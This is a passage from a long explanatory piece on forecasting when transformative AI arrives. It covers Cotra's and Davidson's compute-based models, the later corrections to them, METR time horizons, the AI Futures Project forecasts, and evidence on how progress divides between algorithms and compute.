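A calculation with constant growth shows how such a formula produces a date. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Davidson's best guess for AGI was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 12.5 orders of magnitude more. Suppose software efficiency and FLOP per dollar each double every two and a half years (1.32× a year), and spending grows slightly faster than 2× a year. Effective compute then grows about 3.6× a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude. Dividing 12.5 by 0.556 gives about 22 years, for a date of around 2042.

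This calculation is a simplification, not the output of either model. Cotra's growth rates change over time and eventually fall, while Davidson's rise as AI begins to speed up research. But the arithmetic shows which inputs matter. Raising the requirement tenfold delays the date by less than two years. Raising it ten-billion-fold, from 10^31 to 10^41, delays it by 18 years. If effective compute instead grows just under 2.5× a year, roughly what Cotra's projections imply for the years immediately after 2025, reaching 10^36 takes 32 years rather than 22.

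A forecaster can therefore be very uncertain about the brain and still produce a fairly narrow range of dates, provided that exponential growth continues for decades. Uncertainty about the growth rate widens the range more. Changing either number does not test whether 10^36 FLOP would produce AGI.

### Crossing four orders of magnitude

Davidson counts an AI as AGI only if it can "readily" perform cognitive tasks. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, "readily" means that organisations that made it a priority could, within a year, profitably make the changes needed to use the AI. He weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. In his model, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of these tasks, which he thought would be worth about $10 trillion a year, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. Automating a task requires both a capable model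 and enough computing capacity to replace everyone who does it.

Davidson's best guess was that training the second kind of AI would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute than training the first (10^36 rather than 10^32), with anything from one to eight orders plausible. The evidence was thin and gave conflicting estimates. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of similar quality might cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and IQ among people suggested about two, though he described one step in that comparison as "extrapolating heroically". If AI could do a fifth of human tasks after short-horizon training but needed long-horizon training for the rest, the gap would be more than five orders of magnitude.

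Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy calculates takeoff speed in stages. He first ignored any help from AI itself. Developers could add about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while their largest run took a growing share of the world's AI chips, and about 0.4 once that share could no longer grow. At an average of 0.5, crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years. A more careful simulation with further bottlenecks gave twelve years.

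He then let AI do some of the research. If AI does half the tasks in research and development, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. Output may rise as much as eightfold if developers run enough AI systems, although the tasks only people can do still slow progress. Better software and chips then allow larger training runs, which automate more tasks, and so on. With this feedback, the best-guess time fell from twelve years to five.

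Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. He discarded combinations implying that AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy, which reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The median takeoff lasted about three years, but takeoff took less than 0.8 years in one run in ten and more than 12.5 years in another one in ten.

The same simulation gives a median date of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks. By Davidson's reckoning the equivalent date for Biological Anchors is 2053, although both use the same distribution of training requirements. He put the difference down mainly to the help from earlier AI systems, worth about six years in his best-guess scenario, and to faster growth in spending, worth about two. His best-guess results for three fixed requirements were:

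| AGI requirement with 2020 algorithms | Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | Biological Anchors: transformative AI | Davidson: full automation of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 3 orders of magnitude | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 4 orders of magnitude | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 FLOP | 6 orders of magnitude | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the compute requirement for AGI a millionfold delays Davidson's date by only 12 years, partly because he paired higher requirements with wider gaps between useful AI and AGI. In his model, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings AGI sooner, because useful AI arrives long before AGI and has more time to speed up research.

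Davidson also considered the compute a model uses to answer questions. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and choosing the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimated that if longer thinking could make up for a smaller training run in general, the run needed for full automation might shrink by one to three orders of magnitude, or more. Including this trade-off made his best-guess date about five years earlier.

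### Where the models assume sufficiency

Neither report can produce a date without the sufficiency claim, that enough compute with roughly known methods would produce human-level AI. Davidson explicitly assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had two to five years to experiment with it. He lists this assumption first among his "notable assumptions and limitations". In his framework, better algorithms only reduce the amount of compute needed, and AGI comes from improving and scaling up current approaches, not from a new paradigm.

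In the history Sutton describes, the winning methods were new, but Davidson's formula can represent a new method only as a larger software multiplier. This works well when the new algorithm does the same job with less compute, but badly when the old one could not have done the job however much compute it had.

Cotra builds the claim into her report's question. Asking how much compute a transformative model would take with 2020 methods presupposes that some amount would be enough. Her distribution allows for the possibility that no amount would be enough only in the 10 per cent she reserved for requirements above all the anchors. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, precisely describes the model's output as the probability that the required compute "would be attainable in a given year". Other summaries instead give the probability that the technology will have arrived.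 Another Astral Codex Ten essay, *Biological Anchors*, reports that Cotra found a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031.

Cotra did the same when she adopted 2050 as her median for transformative AI itself, but she did not think the two probabilities were identical. She expected the model's probabilities to be too high for the near future, when obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and too low for the distant future, by which time researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI.

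Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, explained the assumption to a general audience in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He considered Cotra's method the best available for estimating when transformative AI would arrive. He wrote that it assumes transformative AI would "(likely) follow" if someone could pay for all the computing power. But developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and, perhaps most importantly, find a way to give an AI a huge number of attempts at the task that matters. This last step might be prohibitively difficult for something like original science.

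Karnofsky accepted that Biological Anchors treats compute as if it were the only major blocker to transformative AI, though he thought it probably was not. He used the report to set rough bounds on the date, and did not expect anyone to build transformative AI in the way it describes. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method, Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism targeted assumptions the report explicitly does not make. A forecaster can calculate as if compute were the only major blocker without believing it, but still needs some reason to think that the other blockers will be overcome by the resulting date.

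### The case for sufficiency

Part of the case comes from the history of machine learning. Epoch AI points out that many successful neural-network designs were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them. This is very close to Sutton's argument. Epoch AI adds that scaling laws show regular returns to compute, and that compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010 while algorithmic efficiency had grown only 44-fold since 2012. The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the fastest-growing input is not necessarily the one limiting progress, and the figure of 44 measures savings on a single image-recognition task.

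A more general argument is based on evolution. If human intelligence has some special ingredient, natural selection produced it without understanding it, so a search on the same scale should be able to find it again. Karnofsky considers the evolution anchor very conservative because machine learning makes progress much faster than natural selection does. Cotra was more guarded, calling an amount of compute "likely to be sufficient", "although I am not confident", as quoted in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

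The post objects to treating the evolution anchor as an upper bound. Animals evolved in a physical world that already existed, but anyone repeating the process on a computer would have to simulate the world as well as the creatures, and the world might take more compute. Cotra thought that simulating the creatures' brains would probably take most of the compute, but acknowledged that this was less clear than for the other anchors. The objection means that 10^41 FLOP is not guaranteed to be enough, though it does not show that the required compute is infinite.

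In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, approached the question without biological comparisons. In his essay "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), he asked what developers could build if they suddenly had a trillion times as much compute as they had in 2020. In Karnofsky's summary, Biological Anchors imagines a massive amount of computation, and less could easily be enough.

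Twelve orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 used is about 3 × 10^35 FLOP. Four of Cotra's six anchors, which carry 60 per cent of her weight, have medians below that. A reader who feels almost sure that this much compute would be enough therefore disagrees with her, and should expect transformative AI sooner than she did. If effective compute grew at the constant 3.6× a year used earlier, it would reach that level in less than 22 years. The thought experiment is useful because people can judge systems that engineers can picture, without deciding whether a brain resembles a neural network.

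It still appeals to intuition, though, and imagining a use for a trillion times more compute is much easier than making one work. The obstacles that Karnofsky lists apply here too. Extra chips do not supply a training environment for scientific discovery, or a reliable way to score a discovery whose value won't be clear for ten years. With so much compute, developers could simulate more and try more designs, which would help with both problems, but the two sides disagree about how much it would help.

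A more sweeping objection is that present methods only recognise patterns, and that no amount of training will give them human understanding. Karnofsky doubted that the two were deeply different, and noted that people who made this argument had been poor at predicting which tasks would be hard for AI. He added that even if a breakthrough is needed, the forecast is too early only if researchers cannot make that breakthrough in several decades, with abundant compute and growing funding and talent.

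This reply is probably the best defence of the forecasts, but it replaces the claim that known methods would be enough with a prediction that researchers will find the missing methods by the time the compute is affordable. Cotra's date of 2052 left about three decades for that work. The argument is weaker for forecasts that put the necessary compute only a few years away.

Cotra's formula estimates how many data points a model needs and how much compute it takes to process them, but it leaves out the work of collecting the data or building environments that generate them. Open Philanthropy lists the same omission among the limitations of Davidson's model. Davidson thought it could push the result either way, since takeoff would be slower if good data took a long time to produce and faster if developers could increase the supply quickly. He also noted that the amount of high-quality data was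 not already doubling every one to three years.

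## How did the compute-based forecasts fare, and what replaced them?

Cotra and Davidson forecast dates decades ahead, but anyone could check the yearly growth rates in their models within a few years. In 2025, John Crox compared the rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used that comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to work out why both forecasts now look too late.

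### Where the growth rates went wrong

According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They came close on how much developers would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, but they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, which halves the compute needed for a given result about every 32 months. Epoch AI's figure is a threefold gain each year, which halves it in less than eight months.

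| Component | Expected growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8× (3.6 divided by 1.3) | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The constant-growth calculation used earlier gave a date of about 2042 at 3.6× a year. Correcting only the error in physical compute moves the date to 2039, while correcting only the error in algorithms moves it to 2034. Correcting both gives 2032.

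Cotra and Davidson forecast compute fairly well but still missed by about a decade, mostly because of inputs other than compute. This is a problem for anyone who thinks compute is the decisive input. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and her estimate of it relied mainly on one study of image classifiers.

The compute forecast looks less accurate in Crox's own figures, which compare Epoch AI's measurements with the settings in the interactive version of Davidson's model. In those settings, effective compute grew about 2.5× a year, while the measured rate was 12×. The settings for physical compute multiply to roughly 1.9× a year, against a measured 4× to 5×. On this comparison, physical compute and algorithms each account for about half of the miss. The accuracy of the compute forecast therefore depends on which version of it one checks.

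### How the corrected model reached 2030

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Epoch AI's numbers replace the old ones. Crox reached that date only by also reducing the compute AGI would require. Updating the growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

For this second step, Crox ignored the brain and started from existing AI. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research and development, and put their training at about 10^27 effective FLOP. Davidson had estimated that automating all of the tasks would take six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1 per cent of them. The gap from 2.5 per cent is slightly smaller, so full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude less than Davidson's 10^36.

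The lower requirement alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then assumed that growth in compute and algorithms would slow, and considered three scenarios. The central one reached full automation in 2027 or 2028, the conservative one in 2035, and the aggressive one in 2026, which leaves little time for it to come true. The mean was about 2030.

Crox called the first change uncontroversial and the second more debatable. The 2.5 per cent figure was a judgement, and he acknowledged that a true value of 0.25 or 15 per cent would shift the result substantially. So the corrected model's agreement with today's forecasts is weaker evidence for the original method than it appears, because about half of the correction came from measured growth rates and the other half came from replacing Cotra's biological anchors with an estimate of what AI could already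 do.

The error also exposed a weakness in how the original forecast expressed uncertainty. Cotra gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised her model for using single values for core variables such as algorithmic efficiency. Alexander argues that if she had given those variables ranges too, a formal sensitivity analysis could have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040.

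### Did a new paradigm make the calculation irrelevant?

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the forecast's basic assumptions. He distrusted the biological anchors and expected a paradigm change that no multiplier for better algorithms could represent. In Alexander's analogy, engineers could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and it makes little sense to describe that change as flight becoming cheaper. Yudkowsky also argued that if current methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so AI would arrive before Cotra's date.

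Karnofsky replied that he used Biological Anchors only to set rough bounds, which is a fair answer to the charge of false precision. But bounds wide enough to include both 2030 and 2050 give little help to someone deciding which date to prepare for, and many readers used the median to make that decision.

In 2026 Alexander judged that Yudkowsky had been right about the direction of the error but, so far, wrong about its cause. Progress had remained fairly smooth and measurable. Alexander saw only one important break after Cotra's report, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and he did not think it was the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind.

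A 2026 rejoinder to Alexander's review disputes this, arguing that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky meant because they altered how performance scales with compute, the one regularity Cotra relied on. GPT-5, for example, improved greatly on GPT-4 without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. A commenter answered that the gain was large but limited, since long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

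Crox's growth rates excluded the new reasoning techniques but still brought the forecast forward by more than five years, so the original miss can be explained without a new paradigm. Reasoning models better explain why progress has sped up since 2024, a change that neither Cotra's model nor Davidson's represents well.

In the rejoinder, the critic also objected to combining rough guesses. Multiplying five estimates, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives an answer that is off by less than a factor of five, because the errors partly cancel. This only works if every estimate is relevant. The critic argued that the computation done by nematodes, which dominates the evolution anchor, has no bearing on how much computation AI needs, and that a method that can produce such an anchor should be distrusted elsewhere too.

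Alexander had already answered part of this. He wrote that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. The anchors also matter less when effective compute grows quickly. At about tenfold a year, a requirement that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by only three years. But this defence assumes the sufficiency claim, which averaging anchors cannot establish.

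### Did the result rest on Moore's law?

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Biological Anchors was an elaborate restatement of one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, almost any requirement, however absurd, eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor strikes first, and that it is still useful to calculate a date from them. He added that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down.

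Recent data mostly support the reply. Epoch AI has found that the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by roughly half each year since 2023. Without that improvement, effective compute would grow about 7.1× a year instead of 10.7×, and the date in the constant-growth calculation would move from 2032 to 2035. Cheaper chips matter more over several decades, because spending cannot keep growing faster than the economy, so the objection is stronger against Cotra's later dates than against a forecast for 2030.

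Nostalgebraist also pointed out briefly that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on thin evidence, and that a complicated model can depend on one or two such numbers. Moore's law turned out to be the wrong example, but in Alexander's comparison the algorithmic progress forecast caused most of the error.

### METR's time horizons

Newer forecasts start from what AI systems can do. Many use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent completes with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert takes. A 50 per cent horizon of two hours means the agent would succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent itself may take much more or less time.

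At METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones, then tested AI models on the same work. To get a horizon from such results, METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures. A simple version is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, so the choice of reliability makes a large difference.

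METR's time horizon differs from the "horizon length" in Cotra's model. Cotra's term refers to how long a model in training waits for feedback, while METR's measures the difficulty of tasks a finished model can do. A model trained with quick feedback could still have a long METR horizon if its skills carried over to longer tasks, a possibility Cotra considered.

From 2019 to 2025, the 50 per cent horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and found the same long-run rate, 196 days, when it combined the new results with its old estimates for early models. Recent growth has been much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on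 new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. An error in those human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

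A more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. If real work merely lags behind the benchmark, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October, so the gap was widening. The extrapolated figures were also inferred from other benchmark scores, which adds some uncertainty to the ratios.

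METR's basic trend plots models' time horizons against their release dates and does not include compute. Its slope combines whatever more compute, better algorithms and more training data contributed. A forecaster can extend the line without believing that compute drives progress, but must assume that the combined effect of these inputs will continue. A slowdown in chip supply could break the trend, and the formula could not predict the break.

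### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates coding and reaches superintelligence during 2027. One of the models behind it extended METR's trend to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI as productive as a leading AI company would be with 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. With median settings, the model gave an arrival date of January 2027.

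That date depended on growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The forecasters expected such growth because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. With ordinary exponential growth, the same model gave September 2028.

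AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this model in December. It projects how much computing power and human labour the leading company will have, then calculates how fast the company's software improves and how much effective compute results. It uses METR's data to relate effective compute to time horizons. A forecaster chooses the horizon at which AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder, and the model calculates when effective compute will be high enough to reach that horizon.

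The structure is close to Davidson's, with coding tasks in place of the brain. Compute is an explicit input, which companies use both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Even so, in most of the simulations, more than half of the progress towards AGI comes from software.

The *AI 2027* model had included growth in compute only crudely, and had left experiment compute out as an input to software progress. With median settings, the new model moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five-year difference as follows:

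| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Updated settings, mostly for time-horizon growth | about 1 year later |
| Smaller speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years later |
| Slower projected growth in compute and labour | about 1 year later |
| Experiment compute added as an input | about 1 year later |

Part of the two-year change came from correcting mistakes. The old model had left out the tendency of software improvements to get harder to find, and a bug had overstated how much intermediate AI systems would help.

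Using the new model still requires a judgement about how long a time horizon is enough for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo wondered whether it would need a horizon of one month at 80 per cent reliability or a hundred years. The shape of the trend matters almost as much. With his settings, switching from faster-than-exponential to exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, although a four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030. Lifland adjusted the model's median of late 2030 to mid-2032 for his own forecast, mainly to allow for unknown errors and data shortages.

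The forecasts moved earlier again as new results arrived. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and had cut the 80 per cent horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

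By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted a measure other than time horizon for estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they acknowledged that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They preferred to use coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and also considered revenue. Compute remains an input with either measure.

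### What happens if compute growth slows?

Training compute cannot keep growing several-fold a year indefinitely. Crox expected money to become a serious constraint around 2030, when the data centres for training and running one generation of models might cost close to $1 trillion. He therefore projected that growth in physical compute would fall from about 4× a year to 2.5× in the early 2030s.

The effect of slower compute growth on time horizons depends mainly on whether algorithms keep improving at the same rate. This estimate assumes that the long-run doubling time of seven months comes from annual growth of 3.6× in physical compute and 3× in algorithmic efficiency. If compute growth falls to 1.5× a year and algorithmic progress is unaffected, the doubling time lengthens to about 11 months. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, because researchers have fewer chips for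 experiments, it lengthens to about 22 months. Increasing the time horizon from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would take 3.6 years at the old rate, 5.7 years in the first case and 11.4 years in the second.

This calculation assumes that the relationship between horizons and effective compute stays constant, and it leaves out research done by AI. The AI Futures Model includes both effects of compute, as well as AI's contribution to research. Its one-year delay reflects only a modest reduction in projected growth, combined with slower growth in labour, so it does not show that a severe chip shortage would cause a delay of only one year.

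A slowdown could also come before total compute growth falls. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, attributes some of the recent speed to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. Developers could quickly multiply the compute used for reinforcement learning while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it took a sizeable share. The analysis predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, and Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in December 2025. METR's November figures do not show this slowdown yet.

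### The November 2026 revisions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure between 1.3 and 3 times that rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR said that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

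Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4 per cent. Unless developers deliberately slowed down, the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

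Some of the methods behind the new date contain no separate term for compute. One extends recent gains in AI's "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and gives mid-to-late 2027. Another extends Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated and gives late 2027. The AI Futures Model still includes compute, but its authors kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. Also requiring that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May made the date later.

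Tadepalli's main objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) is that faster AI research does not establish faster progress everywhere else. An AI that excels at research may still lack data from other fields, and METR did not study whether the acceleration would carry over to them. Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. METR found that faster growth in training compute was not a large part of the explanation, but Tadepalli thinks that more compute for experiments probably was. If so, forecasts that attribute nearly all of the acceleration to AI are too optimistic about how fast progress can continue when experiment compute grows more slowly.

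## How much of AI progress comes from compute rather than better algorithms?

Cotra and Davidson's dates came out too late largely because algorithms improved faster than they expected. A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast algorithms improve, and whether they would keep improving if compute stopped growing. Researchers can count FLOP, at least roughly, but they have to infer an algorithm's quality from the compute it saves. Recent experiments suggest that some of these savings appear only when developers also use more compute.

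### Measuring an algorithm in compute

The standard measure of an algorithmic improvement is its compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer needs 10^20 FLOP to reduce a language model's error to a chosen target with an old training method, and 2 × 10^19 FLOP with a new one. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 5, because adopting it helps as much as having five times the compute. A "method" here includes the design of the network, the procedure for adjusting its parameters, and how the developer divides compute between a bigger model and more data.

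*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a new method separately for each amount of compute, C. If the new method performs as well with C / f(C) as the old method does with C, the gain is f(C). To measure it, researchers train models with both methods and record how much compute each needs to reach the same error. They can also remove one component from a modern model and measure how much more compute the model then needs, a test called an ablation.

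The gain from a new method can change with scale. In the simple scaling law E = k × C^(−a), a new method with the same exponent a as the old one gives the same gain at every scale. If the new method has a larger exponent, b, its gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a is 0.08 and b is 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.6. A gain of 10× at 10^18 FLOP would then become 100× at 10^23 FLOP.

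Researchers can't easily retrain other people's old models with one part changed, so they usually estimate how much performance should have risen from compute alone and credit the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity growth. The method has the same weakness, because the remainder includes everything else that changed, such as better data.

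### From 44-fold to 22,000-fold

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, or about 1.7× a year, which means it halved about every 15 months. Moore's law would have delivered about 11× over those seven years. The measurement is unusually clean because the target stayed fixed, but it covers only one task.

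Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of language models and estimated a much larger gain, with algorithms becoming about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. This halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho's team also estimated that raw compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude, compared with a little over four for algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, raw compute therefore accounted for just over 60 per cent of the growth in effective compute.

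Ho's estimate of the gain from algorithms may be too high, because compute and algorithms improved together and their effects are hard to separate statistically. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the gain by about a factor of ten. That would leave roughly 2,000× and raise compute's share of the total to about 68 per cent, with algorithms contributing about a third. Compute contributes more than algorithms under either estimate.

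### Looking for the missing gains

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from individual innovations. They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of network that has dominated language modelling since its invention in 2017. They varied one component at a time, including the method for representing word order and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters). Most changes produced less than a twofold gain.

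Together, the innovations they tested made a modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. The researchers then added published estimates for three things they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total to about 76×, which is still 290 times too small.

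They suspected that the rest appears only at larger scale. To check, they trained three families of models at a range of sizes: modern Transformers, Transformers without the main improvements made since 2017, and LSTMs. As compute grew, error fell at almost the same rate in the two Transformer families, so the later improvements seem to help about as much at any scale. But error fell faster in Transformers than in LSTMs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

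The other gain that grew with scale came from changing how developers split compute between model size and data. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most extra compute into bigger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022, the DeepMind researchers who built the Chinchilla model found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two approaches perform similarly at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but Kaplan's wastes more and more compute at larger scales.

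Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan recipe to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

In the revised version of the study, two innovations make up 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000×. The researchers think better data, other innovations they left out, or errors in the LSTM curve could explain the difference.

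These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and a small error in the slope of a curve becomes a large one over several orders of magnitude. When the researchers varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, the two innovations still made up most of the gain. They estimate that Transformers were 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2017 levels of compute, which is close to the 60 times in Ho's analysis, but the figure of 352× for 2023 is much less certain.

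The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because the field spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better tuning might narrow the gap. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's recipe, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they were. Earlier studies disagree about whether a network's design affects the scaling exponent. Two found little change across designs or optimisers, while one on speech found that Transformers improved faster than LSTMs. The experiments are good evidence that some algorithmic gains grow with compute, but they can't establish that the share is 88 per cent rather than, say, 60.

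### Can compute and algorithms be multiplied?

Effective compute, the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency used in Davidson's model and most later ones, makes sense only if a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale. If the Transformer makes training 29× more efficient in a small run and 352× in a large one, a forecaster has no single number to multiply compute by.

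The rate of algorithmic progress also becomes unclear, because it depends on which older architecture is the baseline. If developers invented nothing for five years but trained larger Transformers each year, each new model would look more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM trained with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on steadily growing compute. Algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2×, so the growth rate is zero.

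They therefore suggest that growing compute, rather than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain most measured algorithmic progress. This fits Sutton's argument. The Transformer is a better algorithm, and someone had to invent it, but much of its advantage comes from making better use of large amounts of computation. Crediting its success to compute or algorithms alone would be misleading.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas. In the conventional one, capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Their extreme alternative is

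capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose A is 100 and T is 10. In the conventional formula, capability is 1,000, and making the algorithms ten times better raises it to 10,000. In the alternative, capability is 100, and better algorithms don't change it at all, because there isn't enough compute to use them. Ten times more compute, on the other hand, raises capability a hundredfold. Nobody thinks the real relationship is this stark, but a forecast that uses the first formula will be badly wrong if the truth is closer to the second.

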